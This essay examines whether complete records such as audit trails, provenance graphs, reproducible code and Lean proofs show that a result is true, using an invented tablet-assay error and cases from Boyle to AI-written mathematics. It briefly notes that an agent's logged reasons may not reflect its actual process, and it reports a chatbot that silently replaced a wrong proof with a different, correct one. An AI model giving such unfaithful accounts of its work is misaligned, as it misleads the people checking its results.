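# Audit trails and scientific validity: does a complete record of how a result was produced show that it is true?

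## What an audit trail records and what makes a result valid

An audit trail is a dated record of the data, steps, choices and outputs behind a result that lets a later reader reconstruct how it was produced. Drug manufacturers keep audit trails because regulators require them. Scientists keep something similar when they publish their data and code, and developers of AI systems store logs of what those systems do. A full record makes a result easier to check, but whether it also makes the result more likely to be true is a separate question, as an invented case shows.

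A laboratory checks whether a batch of tablets contains the 50 mg of drug printed on the label. It uses high performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates the components of a dissolved sample and draws a peak for each one, with an area proportional to the amount present. To convert areas to milligrams, the analyst weighs out 50 mg of a reference powder, assumed to be pure drug, and runs it through the same instrument. A script then compares the two peaks. But the powder has absorbed moisture in storage and a tenth of its weight is water, so the analyst has weighed out only 45 mg of drug. A tablet that gives the same peak as the powder also contains 45 mg, 5 mg less than the label states, but the script reports 50 mg. Anyone who reruns the script on the stored data will get the same wrong result.

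### The contents of the record

*Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on record-keeping under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), defines an audit trail as a "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record" that allows someone to reconstruct how an electronic record was created, modified or deleted. For an HPLC run, the trail should include the user's name, the date and time, the settings that fix where each peak begins and ends, and the details of any reprocessing, with a justification. The settings matter because an analyst can make a peak look smaller or larger by moving the baseline under it. If a laboratory has good scientific grounds for discarding a test result, the batch record must still contain the original figure and the investigation report that justifies discarding it.

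Under the guidance, data should also be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate, which the industry shortens to ALCOA. The tablet laboratory could satisfy an inspector on most of these criteria. The balance did read 50.0 mg for that analyst on that day. The mistake was to treat the weight of the powder as the weight of the drug. US drug regulations require firms to document certain activities as they perform them and, separately, to keep laboratory controls that are "scientifically sound", so a firm can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. The FDA makes a similar distinction for software. A firm can show that its production software meets every specification and still not know whether a given production record from that software contains the correct calculations, so it has to validate that workflow separately.

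Outside the drug industry the usual word for this kind of information is provenance. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, the data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as its standard for provenance, define it as a record of who and what had a part in making a piece of data or an object, in shaping it or in passing it on. The model describes this with entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities or with them. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. A few relations connect them. Part of the tablet record, in the standard's own notation, would look like this:

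```
entity(peak_areas)
entity(powder_weight)
entity(script_v3)
entity(drug_content)
activity(calculation)
agent(analyst)

used(calculation, peak_areas)
used(calculation, powder_weight)
used(calculation, script_v3)
wasGeneratedBy(drug_content, calculation)
wasAssociatedWith(calculation, analyst)
wasDerivedFrom(drug_content, powder_weight)
```

The record can be drawn as a graph, with the first six lines as nodes and the last six as arrows from each item to whatever it depended on. Traceability means that someone can follow a claim back to the data, code or source it came from. The tablet result is fully traceable. A reader can follow the arrows from the drug content back to the powder's weight, which is the faulty number. A chemist who knows that reference powders absorb water may ask about moisture at that point, but most other readers will not question the weight.

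The last line of the example needs more care than the rest, because an activity may use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. Moreau and Missier give the case of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. Their model does not specify how to establish a derivation, so the record contains only its writer's assertion that there was one. The model does allow a provenance record to be treated as an entity, so a second record can be used to document who wrote the first and when.

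### Reproducible, robust, replicable, valid and true

Scientists have several words for a result that survives checking, and for a long time they used them loosely. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of them. The SCORE programme, which the Center for Open Science describes as a large study of credibility in the social and behavioural sciences, makes the same distinctions.

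A result is reproducible if the same data and the same analysis give it again. The tablet result passes.

A result is robust if the same data lead to the same conclusion under other reasonable analyses. A second analyst might draw the baseline differently, use the median of the tablets instead of the mean, or leave out the most extreme tablet. The figure might move to 49.7 or 50.2 mg, but the batch would still appear to match its label, because all these analyses rely on the same wrong weight.

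A result is replicable if new data on the same question give the same finding. Replication can expose an error only when the new data do not share the error's source. If the laboratory tests fresh tablets next month but weighs out more powder from the same damp bottle, it will find 50 mg again. Another laboratory using a dry bottle will find 45 mg, and the two will then have to work out which of them is wrong.

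Validity concerns the method and the reasoning. A result is valid if its method measures what it is meant to measure and its conclusion follows from the evidence. The correct calculation for the tablets is

drug content = W × p × (tablet peak area ÷ powder peak area)

where W is the weight of the powder and p is the fraction of that weight that is drug. The laboratory's script leaves p out, which amounts to setting it to 1. With W = 50 mg, equal peaks and the true p of 0.9, the content comes to 45 mg. The script therefore measures the tablet against the powder, and that equals the amount of drug only if the powder is pure.

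A valid result can still be false. Suppose the laboratory corrects for water and tests ten tablets, which by chance are stronger than the rest of the batch. The method is sound, but the figure for the batch is too high. An invalid result can also be true. Suppose the tablets do hold 50 mg, but the solvent extracts only nine-tenths of the drug, so 45 mg reaches the instrument. The damp powder inflates the result to 50 mg, and the two errors cancel. If the laboratory then opens a dry bottle of the powder, it will report 45 mg.

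A rerun can still be useful. Brodeur and colleagues point out that people who have the original data and code can find coding errors and places where the code doesn't do what the article describes. Someone who opens the tablet script to rerun it may likewise notice that p is missing. But they would find the fault by reading the script, because the rerun alone would return 50 mg without an error message.

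### From Boyle's air-pump to the robot scientist

People reported experiments in great detail long before there were computers. In 1658 and 1659 the instrument maker Greatorex and, above all, Robert Hooke built an air-pump for the natural philosopher Robert Boyle. It drew the air out of a large glass vessel in which Boyle could carry out experiments. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) history of Boyle's dispute with Thomas Hobbes, describes how hard the pump was to keep airtight. Boyle sealed it with cement, pitch and salad oil, and the glass was liable to crack. Pumps were also expensive, and only a handful existed in the 1660s, so most people who read about Boyle's experiments could not repeat them.

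Boyle responded by writing at length. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls the result "virtual witnessing", in which a report is so detailed that readers can picture the experiment and no longer need to attend or repeat it. Boyle deliberately packed his sentences with detail, printed engravings of the actual pump, named respectable witnesses and described failed trials. Repetition would have been better evidence, but it rarely happened, so people had to rely mostly on the written account. Some years after his first book on the pump, Boyle had heard of only one or two others that anyone had got working.

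Shapin reads much of this detail as a way to show readers that they could believe Boyle. An author who admitted that his pump leaked did not seem to be hiding inconvenient results. This is a fair reason to trust his testimony, but it supports his account of what happened in the room more than his interpretation of the experiment. Shapin adds that no report can note every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so even Boyle's long accounts left some out.

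In his writing, Boyle separated his narratives from his interpretations with what he called "a conspicuous interval". His quarrel with Hobbes illustrates the distinction. According to Boyle, Hobbes did not deny any of the experimental facts that Boyle had reported. But as Shapin and Schaffer explain, Hobbes held that the glass vessel remained full throughout, so he rejected the conclusion that the pump had emptied it of air.

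Computers made possible a stricter kind of record, one that readers could run. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) describe how their geophysics group at Stanford put a button in figure captions that recalculated the figure from its data, parameters and programs. In their test of reproducibility, one command deletes every figure marked as reproducible, a search looks for any that remain, a second command rebuilds them all, and someone checks that the rebuilt figures match the originals. Their latest progress report had 246 illustrations. Somewhat more than half were reproducible, and they labelled the rest as not reproducible. They wrote that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert and that "a clerk can do it". A clerk could also rerun the tablet script, but would not be expected to ask about the water.

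In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, two Stanford colleagues, Buckheit and Donoho (1995), turned the idea into a slogan, which de Leeuw (2001) later named Claerbout's Principle in *Reproducible Research*. According to the slogan, an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and the scholarship itself is the full software environment and the instructions that produced the figures. Their reasons were practical. After one 18-hour day, they had a few hundred printed versions of about 30 figures and could not easily tell which ones belonged in the paper. They also tell a story, combined from two real incidents, of an author who left the parameters out of an article because he had forgotten which ones gave the nice picture.

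Buckheit and Donoho's most useful example is a student who reports that a professor's idea does not work. The idea may be wrong, but the program may also be faulty, the parameters may be wrong, or the student may have plotted the wrong aspect of the result. They argue that talking does not settle which it is, and that the professor has to be able to enter the student's computing environment and use it as it stands. This is a good argument for keeping records to help find errors, but someone still has to suspect an error and look for it.

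The robot scientist Adam, at Aberystwyth University in Wales, kept more detailed records than most human laboratories do. *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist* (Yong, 2009) reported that Adam searched for the genes behind certain yeast enzymes by forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments to test them, and evaluating the results. King and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, developed a formal language to describe this research. The description divides the research into more than 10,000 units, nested ten levels deep, and links them to 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* provides the description in Datalog, a logic language that software can search. In May 2010 the university had to correct how the description related the units to one another, which did not change the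 yeast findings. In addition to keeping this record, King and colleagues confirmed Adam's conclusions with experiments done by hand.

### Research agents and their trace logs

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps such as searching, coding, experimenting and writing. Adam did some of this in yeast genetics. Newer agents can take on a much wider range of questions. They are usually built around a language model, a program trained to produce text, which developers connect to a search engine, a system for running code and sometimes laboratory equipment. The W3C model already covers research agents, since it treats running software as one type of agent.

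A trace log stores a research agent's actions, outputs and stated reasons in sequence. If the laboratory gave the tablet data to such an agent, a good log would contain the instruction, the model version, the files the agent opened, the script it wrote, each run of the script and its output, any error messages and retries, and the final report, all timestamped. It might also contain the agent's statement that it treated the reference powder as pure.

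That sentence has a different origin from the rest. The software around the model typically records commands and outputs as they occur, but the model writes its stated reasons, just as it writes the report. A log can therefore contain an exact copy of a calculation next to an explanation that may not describe how the agent chose it. Agent logs are also harder to search than Adam's, because much of their content is ordinary prose with no fixed vocabulary. Anyone could find the missing p in the log, but it might be several thousand lines down.

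## The argument from a complete record to a true result

Imagine that the tablet laboratory's log is perfect. It contains every weighing, every version of the script and every run, and an inspector has confirmed each entry. Many people would count this in favour of the 50 mg, and up to a point they would be right. But several assumptions lie between the log and the drug in the tablets, and people rarely write them down. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

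1. The record is complete and faithful. It leaves out no step, choice or discarded run that affected the result, and its entries describe what really happened.
2. Whoever or whatever carried out the recorded steps did so correctly.
3. Steps of this kind, carried out correctly, usually give true results.
4. The conclusion claims no more than the steps support.

It follows that the result is probably true, but not that it is certainly true, because the third premise covers only what usually happens. The laboratory that corrected for water and then happened to pick ten unusually strong tablets satisfied all four premises and still reported too high a figure. A reader may also have separate evidence against the result, such as an earlier and better measurement. Without such evidence, anyone who accepts the premises has good reason to accept the conclusion, so the strength of the argument depends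 on how well each premise is supported.

### What a reader can get from the record

A record contains a good deal of evidence about whether it is complete and faithful. A reader can compare the analyst's notes with the instrument's automatic log, look for gaps in the run numbers, and ask about a file that changed after the date of the report. The evidence that the procedure was carried out correctly is often better. A reader can compare the code with the written procedure, check the weights against the balance's printout, and rerun the script.

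The record also helps a reader judge whether the conclusion claims more than the tests support. If the analyst tested ten tablets from one batch and the report describes every batch the factory makes, a reader can easily see the mismatch. It is harder to tell whether the ten tablets represent their own batch. Their results give some idea of how much the tablets vary, and the log may show how the analyst picked them. But a reader needs to know something about tablet presses to judge whether the sample could have missed a run of bad tablets.

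The remaining premise is that steps of this kind usually give true results, and nothing in the tablet log supports it. Every entry is accurate, but whether the procedure gives the right amount of drug depends on the purity of the powder, which the log does not establish.

Whether using damp powder was a step carried out incorrectly depends on the laboratory's instructions. If they tell the analyst to multiply by the purity and the script omits this, the analyst made a mistake that a reader can find by comparing the script with the instructions. If the instructions assume the powder is pure, the analyst followed them exactly and the method is at fault. Defining "correctly" to include the choice of method would mean that a reader needs to know chemistry, as well as have the log, to tell whether the analyst worked correctly.

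Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, similarly list three components of a study that is both reproducible and replicable: available raw data, available code and documentation, and a correct data analysis. A published record supplies the data and code, but the analysis may still suffer from poor design, missing data or confounding, where a factor the researchers left out explains the link they found. If a study finds more illness among coffee drinkers only because they also smoke more, every rerun of its analysis will find the same link.

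Measurement scientists use "traceability" in a stricter sense than being able to follow a number back to its source. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a measurement result as metrologically traceable if it can be related to a reference, such as a measurement standard, through a documented and unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which contributes to the uncertainty. If a result depends on several measured quantities, each should have its own chain, and the effort put into a chain should match how much that quantity affects the result. The tablet laboratory's result is not traceable in this sense because the laboratory has no chain for the purity of the powder. It may have calibrated its balance against a standard mass, but a 10% error in the purity shifts the answer as much as a 10% error in the weight.

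The laboratory could fix this by buying powder with a certified purity, but the powder could still take up water after someone opened the bottle. According to a note to the definition, a metrologically traceable result can still be too uncertain for its intended use, and it can still contain mistakes. A laboratory might have a flawless chain for a purity that it knew only to within ten percentage points, but its result would be useless for detecting a shortfall of 5 mg.

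### Why one run cannot show that a method is reliable

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. This view, usually called process reliabilism, is a well-developed theory in philosophy. Beliefs that come from guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation are unjustified because these processes often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

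Goldman calls his theory historical because it makes a belief's justification depend on its past. Although an audit trail is a kind of history, the theory requires the process that produced the belief to be reliable, whether or not anyone recorded it. Goldman allows that people may have forgotten all their original evidence for a belief, be unable to defend it, and still be justified in holding it. By the same reasoning, keeping careful notes on a wild guess does not justify it, because guessing is still unreliable.

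Goldman's theory also explains why the log of a single run cannot show that the method is reliable. A process in his sense is a type, something that can happen many times, because only a type can have a property such as giving true beliefs 80% of the time. A particular run has only one result, which is either true or false. Estimating how often the method succeeds requires many runs and another way to find the right answers. The tablet laboratory might send samples to a second laboratory with its own dry powder and count how often their results agree. Machine-checked proofs are a special case because their steps cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

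It is also hard to say which type a run belongs to. HPLC can be very accurate, but it is much less accurate with a reference powder that nobody has tested for water, and the tablet test is an instance of both types. A narrow enough type contains only one run, so it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Goldman thought that people ordinarily use broad types, but he could not give an exact rule for choosing a type. A detailed record can help a reader place the run in a narrower type, but only if the reader already knows which details matter.

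The theory treats reasoning separately. Nobody expects good reasoning to give true conclusions from false inputs, so Goldman requires only that it usually does so from true inputs. The tablet script meets this standard because it gives the right answer when the weight it receives is the weight of the drug. In this case, it received a different weight. For the conclusion to be justified, the inputs must be justified too, and so must everything they came from.

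Goldman considers a weaker standard that applies only to the last stage of the reasoning, and finds it too weak for knowledge. Yet a rerun often tests only the last stage. *Reproducible Research: A Retrospective* (Peng and Hicks, 2020) explains that researchers who make their work reproducible generally share the "analytic dataset", the data directly linked to the published results. A rerun that starts from this dataset leaves in place any error that entered the data earlier.

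Applying the theory to a laboratory stretches it somewhat, because Goldman confined it to processes inside a person's nervous system. But one of his own examples clearly shows that a process's reliability depends on the world in which it is used. He imagines a benevolent demon who makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is a reliable way to form beliefs. He was unsure whether such beliefs would be justified. The same thinking is unreliable in our world because no demon grants the wishes. Likewise, the tablet procedure would work much better in a desert.

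### Whether a test could have failed

A method's overall success rate may still leave a reader unsure about a particular result. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks what would have happened if that result had been wrong. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she sets a minimum requirement for evidence. Data that agree with a claim are bad evidence for it when the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement even if the claim was false. A claim has passed a severe test to the extent that the test would probably have found any flaws in the claim.

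By this standard, rerunning the tablet script is a severe test of the claim that the script turns the stored data into 50 mg, because the rerun would give a different number if the claim were false. It is worthless as a test of whether the powder was pure, because it gives 50 mg whether the powder was wet or dry. Measuring the water in the powder would have been a severe test of its purity.

A record can list every check that a result passed, but it doesn't show how likely each check was to fail if the result were wrong. The record covers only what happened, so someone has to work out that likelihood from knowledge of the check itself. In statistics, they can often do this by simulating many sets of data in which the claim is false and counting how often the method supports it anyway.

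Mayo uses "auditing" to mean a much wider inspection than a drug regulator's. In *Tour III Auditing* (2018), a later part of the same book, auditing a result includes checking for selection effects, violations of the statistical model's assumptions, and obstacles to moving from a statistical finding to a causal or theoretical claim. A complete record is most useful for finding selection effects.

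Her invented example is Dr Hack, the head of a drug company. His trials show no statistically significant benefit on any of ten measures that the company chose in advance. He then has his analyst slice up the data until some subgroup shows a benefit, and he reports that alone. Its P-value is below 5%, which normally means that chance would produce a difference at least this large in fewer than 5% of trials of a useless drug. After a search like this one, chance will do so far more often. If someone makes N independent tests, each with a false-positive rate α, then

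probability of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^N

With 20 tests at 5%, the probability is nearly two in three.

Dr Hack's report omits N, but a complete record would include it. A reader who has N can calculate how misleading the search was likely to be, but still has to check whether the statistical model fits the patients and whether the drug caused the benefit. In seminar slides, Mayo (2024) writes that a small P-value only "indicates" an effect until someone has audited the assumptions and the selection.

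Some Bayesian statisticians deny that details of this kind affect the evidence. They compare two hypotheses with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. For the same data, the factor is the same whether the researchers planned to stop after 100 patients or kept recruiting until the numbers looked good. Mayo (2025) agrees with the Bayesians she is answering on this point, but considers it a fault. If the Bayesians are right, a record could leave out the stopping plan without losing any evidence.

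Mayo's book replies with a closely related problem, searching for hypotheses. A researcher who searches the data and then picks the best-fitting hypothesis might find that it makes the data about 20 times as probable as chance does. Starting from even odds, the researcher would end up 95% sure of the hypothesis, however long the search had been. The dispute affects what a complete record has to contain. On either view, the analysis rests on a model of how the data arose, which a reader has to judge separately.

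### Disclosure and criticism

The best defence of records is that they make a result more likely to be true, though they don't prove it. Vazire (2017), in *Quality Uncertainty Erodes Trust in Science*, argues that readers cannot judge how strong a study is without the details of its design, data and analyses. Researchers can then make a weak result look impressive with methods such as p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a small P-value. Vazire considers failing to disclose such methods a bigger problem than using them. A reader with Dr Hack's full record would see the ten failed measures and the search, and could give the subgroup result less weight.

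In *Do We Want to Be Credible or Incredible?*, an essay for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire argues that publishing data, code and plans lets critics find a study's mistakes, so whatever survives their criticism is likely to be more credible. But she writes that "transparency doesn't guarantee credibility". In her view, open research that others have scrutinised gets the credibility it deserves, which for some of it will be very little. She also wants scientists to refuse to assign any level of credibility to work that is not open, because otherwise researchers who avoid scrutiny will make bolder claims and win the jobs and grants.

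This reply has good support. Peng (2015) points out that critics could find so many errors in two well-known studies, one on cancer treatment and one on public debt, because the analyses were reproducible.

Open data can also help a sound result. In the mid-1990s, two large American studies linked differences in air pollution between cities to differences in death rates, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited them when it revised its standards for fine particles. Many people demanded the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. Peng and Hicks recount that the Health Effects Institute recruited an independent team to reanalyse both studies. The original relative risks of death were 1.26 and 1.17, meaning that death rates were 26% and 17% higher where pollution was worse. The independent team got 1.28 and 1.18.

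The team's work to that point had shown little except that the arithmetic was right. It went on to try variables that the original researchers had not considered. It also allowed for the fact that pollution and deaths both cluster geographically, which can distort estimates of this kind. This made the estimated effects somewhat smaller but did not change the main conclusions. Even so, the institute said in its final report that no single epidemiological study could establish that air pollution causes deaths. Scores of later studies have reached conclusions similar to those of the two original studies, and Peng and Hicks remark that the originals could now disappear from the literature with little effect on what scientists know.

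Criticism of this sort depends on someone reading the record and recognising the fault. Vazire herself asks what happens if nobody wants to do the thankless work of checking. Leek and Peng compare open data and code to medicine for someone who is already ill, because sharing them helps reviewers and other scientists diagnose a bad analysis but does not prevent one. To prevent bad analyses, they propose training many more people in data analysis and running experiments to learn which methods give replicable results when people with basic training use them. Such experiments would measure how well a method performs for ordinary researchers, and so would supply evidence for the premise that a record leaves unsupported.

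### A thousand hypotheses

How much a record adds depends on what would otherwise go wrong, and some invented numbers show the sizes involved. Researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests give a positive result for 80% of the true hypotheses, a figure known as the power, and for 5% of the false ones. The share of positive results that are true is

share true = (power × number true) ÷ (power × number true + false-positive rate × number false)

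The formula comes from *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). Here the tests give 80 true positives and 45 false positives, so 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true.

If the researchers instead analyse each set of data in seven independent ways and report whichever analysis comes out positive, the formula for repeated tests gives a false-positive rate of about 30%. This produces 270 false positives, so only 80 of the 350 positive results, or 23%, are true. If a complete record shows that the researchers ran one planned analysis for each hypothesis, it rules out this kind of selection, and the share of positive results that are true returns to 64%. This nearly threefold increase is a strong reason to keep records. The share is still below 100% because 45 honest and fully documented tests of false hypotheses came out positive by chance.

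The share of positive results that are true can also fall well below 64% in honest research. If the measurements are so noisy that the tests detect only 20% of the true hypotheses, then 20 of 65 positive results are true, or 31%, even with no selection. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why we say that honesty and transparency are not enough* (2024), warns researchers not to assume that honest, open work would not benefit from outside scrutiny.

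A faulty method has a similar effect. Suppose power is again 80% and there is still no selection, but 90 of the 900 false hypotheses go through a flawed pipeline (a sequence of processing and analysis steps) that gives a positive result half the time. The flawed pipeline produces 45 false positives, and the other 810 false hypotheses produce about 40 more, so 80 of about 165 positive results are true, or 48%. All of them reproduce, including those from the flawed pipeline.

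| Situation | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned analysis per hypothesis | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Hidden selection | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| No selection, noisy measurements | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| No selection, flawed pipeline for 90 false hypotheses | 80 | 85.5 | 48% |

All these figures rest on the simplifying assumptions that each hypothesis is either true or false, that the tests are independent, and that one hypothesis in ten is true, a proportion nobody would know in practice. If half were true, the share in the first row would be 94%. The row for hidden selection keeps the power at 80%, although trying more analyses would also detect some true hypotheses that a single analysis missed. Even if it detected all 100 true hypotheses, the share in that row would rise only to 27%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so it would usually take more than seven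 of them to reach a false-positive rate of 30%. The last row assumes that no true hypothesis went through the flawed pipeline.

That row also illustrates Goldman's difficulty about types. Of the positive results from documented analyses, 48% are true, but the figure is 66% for sound pipelines and zero for the flawed one. A reader who does not suspect the pipeline has no reason to separate the results by pipeline. Once someone discovers the fault, though, readers can use the record to identify the 45 results from that pipeline and set them aside, instead of having to doubt all 165.

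Repeating the studies with new data can remove false positives that no record would reveal. If a second team repeats all the positive studies in the last row on sound pipelines, with the same power and false-positive rate, it will get 64 true positives and about 4 false ones, so 94% of the findings that are positive both times are true. If the team reuses each study's original pipeline, and the flawed one again gives a positive result half the time, the share falls to 72%. To avoid reusing the flawed pipeline, the second team needs to know which pipeline each study used, which it can learn from the record.

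## Proofs and computations: where a record can settle the question

Even a perfect log could not show that the tablet laboratory's method was sound. In mathematics, a record can show that the reasoning is sound. A formal proof sets out every step of an argument in an artificial language with exact rules, which lead from true statements only to other true statements. A computer can check the whole argument, so the reader does not have to assume that the method is reliable, as the four-premise argument required. The check fails if a step is missing, so a file that passes contains the complete justification for its theorem.

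The file also doesn't have to record how the proof was found, because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how many attempts failed first. Dr Hack could find a "significant" result by searching for long enough, but trying thousands of wrong proofs gains nothing, since a sound checker rejects them all.

### What Lean checks

People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, and Lean is one of the most widely used. They usually rely on small programs called tactics to search for steps and fill them in, and many people now let a language model write the code. All of this software can make mistakes. But Lean's kernel, a much smaller program, checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic, so a faulty tactic usually results only in a rejected proof.

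A reader still has to trust the kernel, since a bug there could let a false proof through. Programmers have therefore written independent checkers that can examine the same proof. A reader also has to accept the axioms, the statements that a proof uses without proving them. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. The list also shows whether the proof uses the keyword `sorry`, which leaves a gap to fill later.

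It is harder to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean accepts both of these lines:

```
example : (45 : Nat) - 50 = 0 := rfl
example : (45 : Int) - 50 = -5 := rfl
```

The first line uses natural numbers, which cannot be negative, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The second uses integers. Someone who used natural numbers to subtract a tablet's labelled dose of 50 mg from its actual dose of 45 mg would get a machine-checked proof that the difference is zero. The proof would be correct for this kind of subtraction, but it would not show that the tablet matches its label.

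Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, guards against both kinds of failure in a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. A separate proof checker, Comparator, tests each submission. Software wrote formal statements for 17 problems that had none in an existing library, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom checked each statement against the original problem.

### Erdős problem 124

Bloom also runs a website that collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and it produced a proof in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was right.

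The problem concerns sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and list the powers of each:

1, 3, 9, 27, …
1, 4, 16, 64, …
1, 7, 49, 343, …

Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once? The number 30, for example, is 27 + 3. Erdős asked this about any set of bases d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

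For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

In this form the problem has a short solution. Merge the lists in increasing order. A known result, Brown's criterion, guarantees that every whole number is a sum of entries if the merged list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. Let N be the next entry. For a base d, the powers already used add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the first unused power of d and so is at least N. Adding over all the bases gives

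total of earlier entries ≥ (N − 1) × (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ N − 1

which is what the criterion requires.

Erdős and three co-authors first posed the problem in 1996, in a harder form. In that version, the lists leave out 1, and possibly further low powers, and the bases have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the merged list then starts at 3, so the argument fails at its first step. In 1997 Erdős repeated the problem in two collections without this restriction. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" and that nobody noticed until Alexeev used Aristotle.

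In the thread that Nguyễn began, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that it answered a question Erdős had asked, but said it appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He also wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it in 1997, though he called this pure speculation.

Alexeev believed that his Lean statement faithfully expressed, and slightly strengthened, the one on the website. The website had taken its wording from Erdős, so a reader could trace the theorem back to a page that Erdős wrote and find no mistake in the copying. The reader would see the difference only by comparing that page with the 1996 paper.

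A more recent dispute concerns one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories physicists use for the forces between particles, and called this part of the prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. Woit (2026) objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem does not accept weak existence unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory, which he says OpenAI has not done. In a second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he writes that the physicists' assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose. This check would miss the fault he alleges, because the prose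 could describe the same weak result. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, but a reader can test this objection by comparing the theorem with the official text.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Its next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in November that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

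The first errors became known within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistake, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it.

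Outside mathematicians have so far checked only a small part of the collection. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant and found only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. Poor writing matters more without a Lean proof, because a human reader is then the only check.

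Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The failures don't affect whether a theorem with a Lean proof is true, but they matter a great deal for judging the other results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solved 400 problems and wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,600. A review that caught 99% of the wrong proofs would still miss 36. To estimate how many wrong proofs are in the collection, a reader needs to know the number of failures and roughly how good the review was.

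A Lean proof also does not show how the model found the result, even when it establishes that the theorem is true. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not release the prompts, and quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

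### When the paper and the Lean code differ

Many of these results come as a paper in ordinary mathematical English with Lean code beside it. It is natural to assume that the code verifies the paper, but it may contain a different proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple example. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

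A chatbot was given a wrong proof, which factorises the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the left-hand side equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original proof was sound.

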